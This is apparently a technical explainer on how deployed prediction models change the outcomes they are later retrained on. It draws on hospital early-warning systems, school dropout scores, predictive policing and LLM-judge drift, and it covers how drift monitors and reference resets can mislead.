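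Gower-Winter and colleagues also added artificial performative drift to three real data sets. Detection was nearly perfect for water quality and loan approvals, except at the weakest setting. It failed completely for credit card fraud, where only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent. This is a serious limitation because many case alerts concern rare events. No one has tested the detector on naturally occurring performative drift, and Makowski and colleagues know of no public data set confirmed to contain it.

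The CheckerBoard detector would suit the sepsis ward poorly for two more reasons. It looks for changes that build up during a trial, as when approvals gradually attract more applicants. Treatment that prevents a collapse within hours would affect the beginning and end of a trial equally, so the detector would probably miss the effect. It also requires deliberately wrong predictions, which on a ward would mean withholding warnings about patients in danger. A hospital could instead compare outcomes between patients whose scores staff see and a randomly chosen hold-out group. Liley and colleagues caution, however, that patients in the hold-out group lose any benefit from the score.

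## What deployed early-warning systems show

In the previous section's examples, treatment halved or eliminated a patient's risk, and retraining on the results did serious damage. The damage to expect in a real hospital depends on how often a warning changes what happens to a patient, which few hospitals have measured. Most published figures come from simulations in which researchers take real patient records and change some outcomes according to a rule. Other well-known examples are hypothetical.

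### Field measurements in Toronto

The most direct evidence concerns CHARTwatch, a model that St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto introduced on its general medicine ward in 2020. According to *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022), the software uses vital signs and laboratory results every hour to classify each patient as at high, medium or low risk of dying in hospital or being transferred to intensive care. When a patient is classified as high risk, it alerts the doctors and the charge nurse. The ward averaged about 84 patients and 2.6 alerts a day.

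Staff responded to these alerts. The hospital's protocol calls for measuring vital signs every four hours after an alert, and the share of alerted patients with at least four readings rose from 65% in the first few months to 74% in the winter of 2021–22.

Pou-Prom and colleagues measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.79 in a silent test, when nobody on the ward saw the scores, and 0.76 during the first 19 months of use.

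These routine figures can't show how many patients the alerts helped. The share of alerted patients who went on to die or enter intensive care rose from 17% in the silent test to 26% in use, though it should fall if alerts prevent deterioration. The silent test used data from January to May 2020, when the pandemic was changing the ward, so the two groups of patients may not be comparable.

An alert can also cause the outcome it predicts. A doctor who sees one may move the patient to intensive care sooner, and the transfer then counts as a correct prediction. The hospital also emailed its palliative care team every day about patients newly at high risk, and transfer to palliative care was one of the outcomes the model was trained to predict. A retrained CHARTwatch could therefore learn from self-fulfilling predictions as well as from prevented deaths.

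In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues surveyed clinicians and reviewed patients' charts for 100 consecutive alerts. The clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. They were more likely to act when they agreed. The researchers estimated that about 10% of the alerts prevented deterioration (the effective intervention rate).

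This is a rough estimate. With only 100 alerts, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere between about 5% and 18%. The estimate also depends on judgements about how patients would have fared without the alert.

The effect on the records also depends on whether the 10% is a share of the patients who would otherwise have deteriorated or of all alerts. If it is a share of all alerts, then of 100 alerted patients, about 26 deteriorate anyway and 10 avoid it because of the alert. Without alerts, about 36 would have deteriorated, so the alerts prevented about 28% of those cases rather than 10%.

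### What retraining CHARTwatch might cost

Colacci and colleagues then modelled what would happen if the hospital retrained CHARTwatch on records from after its launch. They were concerned about contamination bias, the error a new model learns because the old model's warnings changed the outcomes now used as labels. They took the intervention rate from the ward but modelled the losses, and they reported the results on a poster, which gives less detail than a full paper would.

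At an intervention rate of 10%, each retraining lowered the AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up over time. A single drop from 0.76 to about 0.74 would hardly be noticeable. Five losses of two percentage points, the worst case consistent with the reported limit, would lower the AUC to 0.66.

The losses may shrink. With an effect as small as 10%, the retraining loop in the previous section would settle almost immediately, so it probably doesn't explain why the losses accumulate. A more likely reason is that each retraining uses a larger share of records from after the launch. If so, the total loss should level off once almost all the training data come from that period.

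Colacci and colleagues also tested a remedy, which they concluded may help. Before retraining, they removed from the data every patient who had received an alert but had not deteriorated, since the alert might have prevented deterioration.

The remedy discards much more than the contaminated records. In the example above, 74 of 100 alerted patients didn't deteriorate, but the alert prevented deterioration in only 10 of them. The other 64 were ordinary false positives, from which the model could have learned. The alerted patients who remain in the data all deteriorated, so a model trained only on their records would estimate the risk of similar patients at close to 100%, when their risk without an alert was 36%. Ordinary retraining would give a much closer estimate of 26%. The remedy might still improve the ranking of patients, and mixing in records from before the launch would reduce the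 distortion. A team that tries it should check the predicted risks as well as the AUC.

### Simulations on hospital records

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier simulation study that shares two researchers with the CHARTwatch poster, made the problem look far worse. In its example, the warning itself causes the harm. A model wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care will die, and the doctors believe it and give palliative care instead of treatment. The patient then dies, so the records show the prediction as correct.

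The simulation used 31,269 patients from MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. About 10% of them had died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted a death and the simulated doctor trusted the prediction, the researchers changed the patient's label from survival to death. They set the initial false-positive rate, the share of survivors wrongly predicted to die, at 20%. They then updated a logistic regression up to 50 times, choosing a new alert threshold after each update to bring the rate back to its target.

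The true false-positive rate kept rising anyway, while the AUC stayed steady. The researchers had to choose each threshold using records that listed some of the model's mistakes as real deaths, so a threshold that met the target on those records missed it on records without those errors.

The AUC can miss this kind of damage because it depends only on the order of the patients' scores. If retraining halved every score, the AUC would not change, but far fewer patients would pass a fixed alert threshold. The small modelled loss for CHARTwatch therefore does not show how much retraining would change the number of alerts or which patients receive them.

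These simulations assume an extreme response to the warnings. If 90 of every 100 patients would survive, a false-positive rate of 20% turns 18 survivors into deaths, so the recorded death rate rises from 10% to 28% in the first batch. No ward would follow a model that closely for long. Adam and colleagues also simulated more sceptical doctors, which greatly reduced the effect.

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) reports a second set of simulations, which again assumed complete trust in most tests but varied the model. The researchers trained neural networks on the first three years of the same database, then updated them every year. A common way to choose an alert threshold is to maximise the F1 score, which balances missed cases against unneeded warnings. Here, this gave a false-positive rate of 19%. A threshold with a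 9% rate was slightly worse at first but led to a better model after 2002, because fewer of the model's errors became labels.

Human correction helped more than a stricter threshold. One model had a false-positive rate of 20%, but only half of its errors changed an outcome, while another had a rate of 10% and all of its errors did. Both started with about the same number of false labels, but the first model's performance declined considerably less. A stricter threshold removes borderline errors but leaves those the model is most confident about, some of which doctors correct when they overrule the model at random.

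Complex models also deteriorated more than simple ones when the initial error rate was high, since a flexible model can fit the false labels more closely. A team that replaces a simple score with a large neural network and retrains it on the same ward's records could see the same problem.

CHARTwatch is meant to give correct warnings that prevent deaths. Neither paper simulates such warnings, and the 2022 paper explicitly excludes them. They remove deaths from the records, whereas the simulated errors add deaths, so changing the simulations' numbers would not make their results apply to CHARTwatch.

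Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated successful warnings in 2023, using 130,000 critical care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. According to HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023), retraining a model that predicts death lowered its specificity, the share of survivors it doesn't flag, by 9% to 39%. The wide range makes a typical loss hard to name, but even a 9% drop would mean many more unneeded warnings on a busy unit.

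Vaid and colleagues also simulated hospitals with more than one model, according to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* If a sepsis model helps doctors prevent sepsis, it also prevents some of the resulting deaths. A hospital that later builds its first model to predict death will train it on records that the sepsis model has already affected. When two models run at the same time, acting on one can make the other's predictions out of date. A quality team that sees drift in one model may therefore need to look for the cause in another. Vaid recommended that hospitals record which patients a model's predictions have affected.

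### How many outcomes warnings change

The simulations differ so much because the researchers chose how often a warning changes an outcome. Studies of clinical benefit give some idea of realistic values for this rate. If a system reduces deaths by 17%, 17% of the deaths that would have occurred without it are missing from the records.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes two sepsis systems with effects of about this size. For the first, deaths in hospital were 18.7% lower among patients whose care teams confirmed the alert within three hours. For the second, deaths were 17% lower after the system was introduced than before. Neither study was randomised. The first result is especially hard to interpret because teams may respond faster to patients who are obviously ill, or on shifts with more staff.

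Another review, *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, found 12 groups that had tried or adopted models to predict deterioration. Five reported on hospital deaths, which fell in four, but only one of these falls was statistically significant. At the hospital with the significant fall, deaths also fell among patients who never met the alert criteria. Training or closer attention to deteriorating patients may have caused some of the improvement. If so, the model's warnings prevented fewer deaths than the overall fall suggests.

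A randomised trial of CONCERN, a warning system based on nurses' records, found a much larger effect. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* cites a preprint in which the system reduced deaths by 35.6%. If that figure holds up, more than a third of the expected deaths would be missing from the data available for retraining. A team that found such an effect would have good reason to keep the system and to avoid retraining it in the usual way.

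*The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) discusses two randomised trials at the other extreme, both of pop-up alerts for acute kidney injury. Doctors used the recommended treatments more in one trial, and in the other they more often stopped drugs that might damage the kidneys, but the alerts did not improve patients' outcomes overall in either. The alerts therefore changed treatment without removing many bad outcomes from the records, so a hospital that judged contamination only by whether doctors followed the alerts would have overestimated it.

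In the first of these trials, 15.6% of patients in the alert group at non-teaching hospitals died, compared with 8.6% in the group without alerts. If the alerts caused this difference, retraining the model on those hospitals' records would build the harm from its own alerts into its estimates of patients' underlying risk.

### The early warning paradox

Training data can become contaminated before a hospital uses machine learning. Logan Ellis and colleagues point out that staff already act on older warning scores based on vital signs. When these scores lead to successful treatment, the training data for the first machine-learning model shows the patients as never having been in danger.

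To illustrate this, the researchers compared how well age and levels of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, predicted death within 24 hours at King's College Hospital in London. Age was a far better predictor than haemoglobin, which did no better than chance. But low haemoglobin can be a sign of severe bleeding, which doctors can treat quickly, whereas they can't treat age. A developer who chose inputs by their accuracy would keep age and might drop haemoglobin. Staff using the resulting model would then go to the oldest patients on the ward before one who was bleeding.

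Logan Ellis and colleagues measured the weak association but did not test the explanation for it. Their comparison didn't separate treated from untreated patients, and haemoglobin may also predict death poorly because many patients have long-standing, mild anaemia. They also didn't retrain a model, so they couldn't estimate how much worse an update would make it.

A hospital team that wants a reference window unaffected by its model will usually choose the period before launch. Those records still contain the effects of earlier scores and habits, so a model trained on them predicts risk under the old standard of care. This is often good enough for ranking patients, as long as the team doesn't describe the result as the risk without treatment.

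### An argument from intensive care

The 2025 review by Balcarcel and colleagues also describes a loop that runs in the opposite direction from the sepsis example. It involves extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Because ECMO is scarce and risky, a hospital might reasonably decide not to offer it to patients whose chance of survival is below 10%.

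Suppose a model gives a 9% chance of survival to patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. None of them gets ECMO, and all of them die. When the hospital retrains the model, the estimate falls to 0%. ECMO may have improved since the model was first trained, so some of these patients could have survived with it, but the hospital has no recent records that would show this.

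A monthly comparison of observed and expected deaths would probably miss the problem. The model predicts 91 deaths among 100 such patients and the hospital records 100, a ratio of 1.10. In the hypothetical hospital from the earlier sections, that is only one standard deviation from the average. After retraining, the ratio is exactly 1.

The figures are invented, and the review doesn't measure how often such loops occur. Its advice for the sepsis type of loop is easier to test. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If clinicians follow them closely and the model appears to overestimate risk, they may be preventing the outcomes it predicts. If hardly anyone follows them, that explanation is unlikely, and the team should look for intrinsic drift or a data fault.

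### What updating does without a loop

Retraining can cause harm even when a model's predictions don't change outcomes. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) measured this in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, using glucose readings from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. A logistic regression predicted which weeks would have more than three episodes of severely high blood sugar. Nobody acted on the predictions, so they couldn't affect the readings.

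The researchers divided each of four data sets into six periods and compared four ways of updating the model. The table shows the range of results across their analyses by sex, age, caregivers' education and household income. Arbitrariness measures how often models trained on different random samples of the same data disagree about a patient.

| Updating strategy | Average AUC | Arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|
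| Never update | 0.59–0.62 | 0.10–0.11 |
| Retrain on the latest period only | 0.60–0.61 | 0.11 |
| Retrain on a random sample of all past data | 0.64–0.65 | 0.09–0.10 |
| Retrain on all past data | 0.64–0.65 | 0.07–0.08 |

Retraining on the latest period was no better than leaving the model alone. A random sample from the whole history, no larger than an average period, did better, so the variety of the data mattered as well as the amount. Training on all past data gave the same accuracy as the random sample and more consistent predictions.

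Between one update and the next, up to 7% of predictions flipped from high risk to low or the reverse. Predictions flipped more often for older children, girls and children from poorer or less educated households. For example, they flipped for 4.2% of older children, compared with 1.3% of younger ones. The AUC didn't always show these differences. On a ward, each flip could start or stop treatment for a patient whose condition hadn't changed, and so alter the next set of outcomes.

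Bilionis and colleagues also conclude that retraining on the latest period consistently widened the gaps between groups, but their averages only partly support this. With this method, the gap in how often the model caught true high-risk weeks was wider between age groups (0.17, compared with 0.12 when the model learned from all past data) but narrower between boys and girls (0.13, compared with 0.16).

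### When automatic updating worked

The COVID-19 pandemic caused so much drift that leaving a model unchanged was clearly a mistake. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) studied 34,912 patients at the Northwell Health hospitals in New York. They trained models early in the pandemic to predict 28-day survival. Survival was 77.0% in the early group and 89.1% among the 25,677 later patients, as variants, vaccination and treatment changed.

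The system checked the latest 2,000 patients and repeated the check after every 500 new patients. It measured drift with the integrated calibration index, the average gap between the predicted and observed chance of survival. A gap above 0.03 (3 percentage points) triggered an alarm and an automatic model update. Chance moves the survival rate of 2,000 such patients by only about 0.7 percentage points, so noise was unlikely to trigger an update.

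Without updates, the calibration error among the later patients was 0.119, almost exactly the rise in survival. This suggests that most of the error came from a general improvement that the model did not account for. Logistic recalibration, which adjusts the old scores with two numbers, reduced the error to 0.016. Changing only one number, so that all the predictions moved up or down together, reduced it to 0.021. The AUC hardly changed, at 0.758 without updates and 0.755 with recalibration.

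More extensive updates didn't do better than simpler ones. For a boosted decision tree model, the most extensive refit lowered the AUC from 0.762 to 0.736, and its calibration was slightly worse than that of the simplest correction. Recalibration suited this kind of drift because the overall level of risk had changed while patients' risk ranking had stayed much the same.

Levy and colleagues compared all these methods on the same patients' records, so the choice of update couldn't affect who survived. Their results show that frequent monitoring and small corrections can handle intrinsic drift well, but not what the same system would do on a ward where its scores guided treatment. If a model's own warnings had raised survival by 12 points, the calibration error would have looked similar, and recalibration would have removed it equally well. Recalibration would also have lowered the estimated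 risk for the patients the warnings were helping.

### Warnings without a record of the response

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran an early-warning system that gave schools a dropout risk score for every pupil in grades 6 to 9. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the system, which used more than 40 facts about each pupil. The department told schools that the predictions could lead to interventions that keep pupils from dropping out, but it gave them no specific guidance on what to do with a score. Nobody systematically recorded what schools did, so it was difficult to find out whether anyone had acted on the warnings.

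If teachers ignored most of the scores, the warnings hardly changed the labels, and the department could safely retrain. If the warnings did help pupils, retraining would carry the same risk as on the sepsis ward. The jump in graduation at the score cutoff, which Farina and Perdomo use as an example, suggests that some warnings helped. Without records of the help each pupil received, the department can't tell which outcomes to treat with caution.

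Other school systems have found clearer effects. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that early-warning systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure. If a dropout model uses attendance as an input, a successful warning changes that input within months, but pupils in grades 6 to 9 normally don't finish school for another three to six years. A detector that compares recent attendance with past attendance would flag the improvement as drift, and the team would have to decide whether to retrain the model without knowing whether those pupils will graduate.

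### What makes the loop strong or weak

A hospital can make a first estimate of contamination by multiplying the model's recall (the share of patients heading for a bad outcome who receive an alert) by the share of those patients for whom the alert prevents the outcome. The result is the share of expected bad outcomes that will be missing from the new records.

Colacci and colleagues assumed a recall of 70% when they tested intervention rates from 10% to 50%. By comparison, *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals have used, missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in a test at a large academic centre, a recall of about 33%.

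| Outcomes prevented among alerted patients at risk | Outcomes missing from records, recall 33% | Outcomes missing from records, recall 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 7% |
| 30% | 10% | 21% |
| 50% | 17% | 35% |

A poor model contaminates its own data less because it flags fewer of the patients who need help. The bottom right figure is close to the reduction in deaths reported for CONCERN, which gives the upper end of the modelled range some real-world support. The top right figure corresponds to CHARTwatch if CHARTwatch's 10% refers to patients who would otherwise have deteriorated. If the 10% refers to all alerts, the missing share is nearer 20%.

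Recall is harder to measure once a model is in use. Pou-Prom and colleagues found that 57% of the patients who died or went to intensive care had at some point been in the high-risk group. But this calculation leaves out patients who avoided both outcomes because of an alert, so the true recall was probably higher. The hospital will underestimate recall by more as the alerts become more effective.

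How much of this reaches the new model depends on which data the team keeps. The developers of CHARTwatch had almost nine years of records from before its launch. Suppose admissions are steady and the alerts prevent 7% of outcomes. If the team retrained on all its records after one year, about a tenth of them would come from the period with alerts, so the training data would be missing only 0.7% of the expected outcomes. After five years, it would be missing 2.6%. If the team retrained on only the latest year, the data would be missing the full 7% from the first retraining.

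How often a model is retrained determines how soon it learns from its own effects and how many times it can change which patients get help. An extra retraining adds few contaminated records if the training set includes all past data, but if it covers only a short recent window, each new version learns almost entirely from outcomes that the previous version influenced. In the first simulations by Adam and colleagues, small updates using only the newest batch caused the fastest rise in false positives, while refitting on all the data caused one of the slowest.

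Old records can also cause problems, however. During CHARTwatch's silent test, St. Michael's switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage. The new values were on a different scale, so the team had to change the data-preparation code before the model could use them. If the team had fed in the new results unchanged, a long history of old results would have made the mismatch worse. Adam and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the Boston intensive care records in which refitting on the past year's data worked best after the hospital changed its electronic record system. But refitting this way was one of the worst options in their own simulation of a feedback loop, which used records from the same hospital.

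## When the response changes the reference, the labels or the judge

After a hospital retrains its model, the drift detector's reference window still contains ratios from the old one. Comparing the new model's ratios with those could flag the replacement itself as drift, so teams often reset the detector and build a new reference from recent data, which also changes what counts as normal.

### How resets can hide a slow decline

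Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of questions correctly, and its detector raises an alarm when accuracy falls three percentage points below the reference. The company's products keep changing, and accuracy slips to 87%. Retraining brings it back to 89%, which the team makes the new reference. The next alarm comes at 86%, and retraining brings accuracy back to 88%.

After five rounds, accuracy is 85% and the detector treats that as normal. The team has recorded five alarms, each followed by an improvement. If the team had also kept the original reference of 90%, the third retrained model, at 87%, would have set off an alarm as soon as it went live.

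Frequent resets can hide a decline even if no alarm ever goes off. If accuracy falls by a quarter of a point each month and the team resets the reference every three months to the average of the latest three months, accuracy is never more than one point below the reference. After two years, the chatbot's accuracy has fallen by six points.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulates the same problem, called bio-creep, in the approval of updates to medical models. Each proposed update lost some sensitivity or specificity and gained half as much of the other. A rule that compared each update only with the latest approved model consistently let performance decline. Rules that required each update to be acceptable compared with every previously approved model controlled the decline.

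But an old reference can become unreasonable. If customers start to ask harder questions, there may be no available model that can reach 90%, and then the alarm will never stop. The team has to decide whether the task has become harder or the chatbot has become worse. Resetting the reference would assume, without checking, that the task has become harder.

### False alarms just after a reset

A new reference window is usually short, so its average is itself uncertain. If the hospital's monthly ratios have variance $s^2$ and the new reference is the average of $n$ months, the difference between a new reading and that average has variance

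$$s^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

The hospital also needs to know how much the ratios normally vary. If it estimates this from the same few months, the ratios in those months may happen to be similar, which would make the alarm limits much too narrow. The table gives the average chance of a false alarm per month with limits at three standard deviations, assuming the ratios are independent and normally distributed.

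| Months in new reference | Standard deviation already known | Standard deviation estimated from the same months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9% | 12% |
| 6 | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| 12 | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Very many | 0.3% | 0.3% |

With three months of data, the hospital can expect a false alarm about one month in eight, compared with one in 370 for a long reference. If it retrains after such an alarm and resets the detector again, its new reference will again have only three months of data. The false alarms tend to cluster, because a reference that is off by chance stays off until someone replaces it.

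The alarm threshold has to match the size of the reference. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents in banks that turns each agent's written reasoning into a list of numbers and compares the average of 100 recent records with the average of 500 approved ones. The comparison's random variation is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100, or 0.012. A team that set the threshold by splitting the 500 approved records in half and comparing the halves would underestimate this variation, because that comparison gives only 1/250 + 1/250, or 0.008.

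In their simulation, that mismatch made the monitor flag unchanged agents about 90% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Simulating the threshold with samples of 500 and 100 removed the problem. The records were artificial, so the 90% isn't an estimate for real agents. But the same arithmetic applies to a reset. If the new reference has only 100 records, the variation rises to 0.020, and the old threshold is too tight.

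### Finding problems where people look

After an alarm, people look more closely at whatever set it off. Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of both billing and delivery questions wrong. After an alarm about billing, the team reviews 900 billing conversations and 100 delivery conversations, and finds 45 errors in billing and 5 in delivery. A dashboard that counts errors would make billing look nine times worse, and the team might then move even more reviews to billing.

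*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this kind of loop in software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police. Its results come from a mathematical model and simulations, not from observing cities that used such software.

The model is an urn with red balls for recorded incidents in district A and black balls for those in district B. Each day, an officer draws a ball to decide which district to visit, then puts it back. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The officer discovers crime at the district's true rate, so the only distortion is that crimes in the district the officer doesn't visit aren't recorded.

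Even if the two districts have the same crime rate, the share of patrols settles at a random value rather than at half. That value depends on the starting balls and the luck of the early draws. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

If the crime rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of patrols sent to B tends towards 100%. A ball for A is added with probability 10% times A's share, and a ball for B with probability 11% times B's share. B's count therefore always grows slightly faster relative to its size.

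However, reaching the limit can take an extremely long time. On average, B's count grows roughly as A's count to the power of 1.1. Starting from one ball each, B would have about 2,000 incidents when A had 1,000, and about 4 million when A had 1 million. With districts this similar, a real police force would be more likely to face a lasting skew than to send every patrol to one place.

Reports from residents reduce the skew because they don't depend on where the police go. Ensign and colleagues estimated rates of drug crime for the two Oakland neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents. By those rates, the busier one should get 56.7% of patrols. Under their formula, it gets about 60% if reports and police discoveries count equally.

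Their correction is to discard discovered incidents in proportion to how often police visit. Suppose police send 90% of patrols to A and 10% to B, and the crime rates are equal. Of 100 discovered incidents, about 90 will be in A and 10 in B. Dropping 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves 9 from each, which correctly shows equal rates. In general, if A's share of patrols is $x$, the expected additions are

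$$x\lambda_A(1-x) \quad\text{and}\quad (1-x)\lambda_B\,x,$$

where $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ are the crime rates. The factor $x(1-x)$ appears in both, so the additions are in the ratio of the true rates. The correction discards 82 of the 100 records in the example. Giving each record a weight inversely proportional to the chance of a patrol would keep them all.

Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland neighbourhoods for 1,000 days, with a small chance each day that any old record would disappear. When the urn contained only police discoveries, every patrol eventually went to the busier neighbourhood. With the correction, that neighbourhood's share of patrols moved towards 56.7%. The researchers also filtered the data going into a version of PredPol, a commercial policing system, without changing the software. Its allocations varied wildly between runs before the filtering. Afterwards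 they were still noisy but fluctuated around the right share.

These results depend on police discovering crime, and residents reporting it, at the true rates. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that crime reporting is skewed by area and type of crime, and that their correction may fail without this assumption. The correction also can't recover information about a place that police never visit.

The chatbot team has an easier remedy, since it knows how many conversations it reviewed. Dividing errors by reviews gives an error rate of 5% for both billing (45/900) and delivery (5/100). This works if reviewers choose conversations at random within each topic. If they open only the billing conversations that look suspicious, even the error rate will make billing seem worse than it is.

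### When a model's outputs become its labels

A team that needs to retrain quickly after an alarm may not have time to collect human labels. It might let the current model label some of the new data, or use records that users have already labelled with the model's help. Some of the current model's errors then end up in the next model's training data.

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies when such errors stay under control. In each round, the training data gain $m$ examples labeled by humans and $k$ labeled by the latest model, and a new model trains on all the data so far. The paper tracks a measure of bias, such as the share of health workers whom the model labels as nurses.

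Suppose two-thirds of the people in a set of photographs are nurses and one-third are doctors, but nothing in the pictures shows which is which. A model that always chooses the most likely label will call everyone a nurse, and if its labels enter the training data, the share of nurses in that data rises. A model that instead labels a random two-thirds of the people as nurses will often mislabel individuals, but it leaves the share unchanged.

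Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the bias in a model's outputs stays within a small amount $\delta$ of the bias in its training data. If this holds throughout, and the error doesn't grow as the data set grows, the total added bias never exceeds

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta.$$

To derive the limit, let $D$ be the extra bias in the training data. In the worst case, the model adds another $\delta$, so its labels have an extra bias of $D + \delta$, while the human labels have none. In the long run, $D$ stops changing when $D = k(D+\delta)/(m+k)$, which gives $D = k\delta/m$. Adding the model's own $\delta$ gives the formula. The bias can reach $2\delta$ if people provide half the new labels, and $5\delta$ if they provide only a fifth.

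In an image classification test, half of the pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the labels, the share of pictures it classified as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points, and overall accuracy had improved because there was more data. The method did much worse when the first model was already biased. In a set of activity photographs, about 70% of the people were labeled female, but the first model predicted female for 90%. After 16 rounds, the model predicted female for 97% when 80% of the labels came from the model, and for 95% when half did.

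In text generation, the results also depended on how the model chose its words. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, produced repetitive text full of quotation marks when it searched for the most likely wording. The average number of quotation marks rose from 2.5 to 5.7 over 13 rounds. This was more than the formula predicted, probably because these models don't meet the calibration condition. When the model chose its words partly at random, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6.

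Taori and Hashimoto assume that the mix of inputs never changes, so their limit doesn't cover retraining in response to real input drift. Their results still show why the share of human labels matters after an alarm. A monitor that checks the new model against labels from the old one will mostly measure how much the two models agree, and both can make the same mistakes.

### When the judge changes

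Many teams use a language model, called a judge, to grade another model's answers. If the judge changes, scores can fall even though the answers are as good as before. A team that responds by editing the graded model's prompt changes a system that had nothing wrong with it.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured this by having old and new versions of three judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. They distinguish three kinds of change:

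- **Origin:** the judge becomes stricter or more lenient but keeps roughly the same ranking. Qwen 3.6 gave higher scores than Qwen 3.5, by about a third of a standard deviation. A team can adjust for most of a shift in the average.
- **Order:** the judge ranks the proposals differently. Gemma 4 was much stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. A team has to score the old cases again.
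- **Resolution:** the judge stops telling cases apart. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments about each. A team shouldn't use such a judge for this task.

With the new Mistral version, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Part of this was randomness, since the new version added only 14 percentage points to the turnover from rescoring the proposals with the same version. The collapse was also specific to the task, as the new version could still distinguish good work from bad on a set of code reviews.

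A newer judge isn't always stricter or better. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations on the proposals, while Qwen's newer judge was more lenient than its predecessor. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive judges on four data sets. The second-smallest Qwen3 model was a robust improvement on the smallest, but there was no robust improvement between adjacent MiniMax releases.

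Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 judge calls before a new version of the judge goes live, using a fixed set of examples from the same task. Their rule gave the right diagnosis for the GPT update, which they confirmed on the larger set of proposals. They chose its thresholds after seeing much of their data, so it needs more testing on other tasks. The check also requires the team to know the judge is about to change.

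### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

A provider may update a judge without telling its users. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes how to use two monitors to detect this while a system is running.

The main monitor tracks the quality of new answers. A cheap judge scores every answer, and a more expensive judge scores a random 30% of them. The monitor raises an alarm if quality on any topic falls clearly below its starting level.

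The other monitor uses anchors, a set of 200 old answers that people have scored. After every five new answers, the expensive judge scores one randomly chosen anchor again, and the monitor compares the judge's score with the human one. The anchors and their human scores never change, so a lasting change in the average gap between the two scores must come from the judge.

The timing of the alarms determines the verdict:

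- If neither monitor raises an alarm, the verdict is no drift.
- If the anchor alarm comes before the main alarm, without it, or within a set number of answers after it (the guard window), the verdict is that the judge changed.
- If the main alarm comes and no anchor alarm follows within the guard window, the verdict is that the system changed.

The anchor monitor works like a series of bets against an unchanged judge. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each anchor:

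$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1 + \lambda_i\,(q_0 - g_i)\bigr).$$

Here $g_i$ is the gap between the judge's score and the human score, rescaled to the range 0 to 1, and $q_0$ is the initial average gap. The size of the bet, $\lambda_i$, depends only on earlier results. The stake grows if the judge becomes harsher, and a matching stake with the sign reversed grows if the judge becomes more lenient.

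If the judge hasn't changed, each factor averages 1, so the chance that a stake will ever reach 100 is at most 1%. There are ten stakes, one for each direction of the five qualities, so the chance that any of them ever causes a false alarm is at most 10%, however long or often the team checks. By comparison, a standard test repeated after every observation gave false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams in one data set and 67% in another.

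The same 10% limit applies to wrongly blaming the judge when only the system has changed. There is no fixed limit on the opposite mistake, blaming the system when the judge has changed. A harsher judge also lowers the scores in the main monitor, which may raise its alarm long before the anchors do. More anchors, more frequent checks and a longer guard window all make this mistake less likely.

Li tested the method on recorded answers from HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot answers, and TL;DR, a set of rated summaries. Each stream had 1,200 answers, and the change came after the first 300. The table shows how often the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 60 runs.

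| Change in the judge | Anchors | Guard window | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version, slightly more lenient | 50, one check every 20 answers | 50 | 4 | 4 |
| New version, slightly more lenient | 200, one check every 5 answers | 300 | 60 | 50 |
| Stricter scoring prompt | 200, one check every 5 answers | 50 | 50 | 57 |
| Stricter scoring prompt | 200, one check every 5 answers | 300 | 57 | 60 |

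The guard window matters little for the new version, because a more lenient judge raises scores and the main monitor detects only drops. The lack of wrong verdicts against the system in those runs is therefore partly a result of the test design. The stricter prompt is a harder test because it lowers the scores in both monitors.

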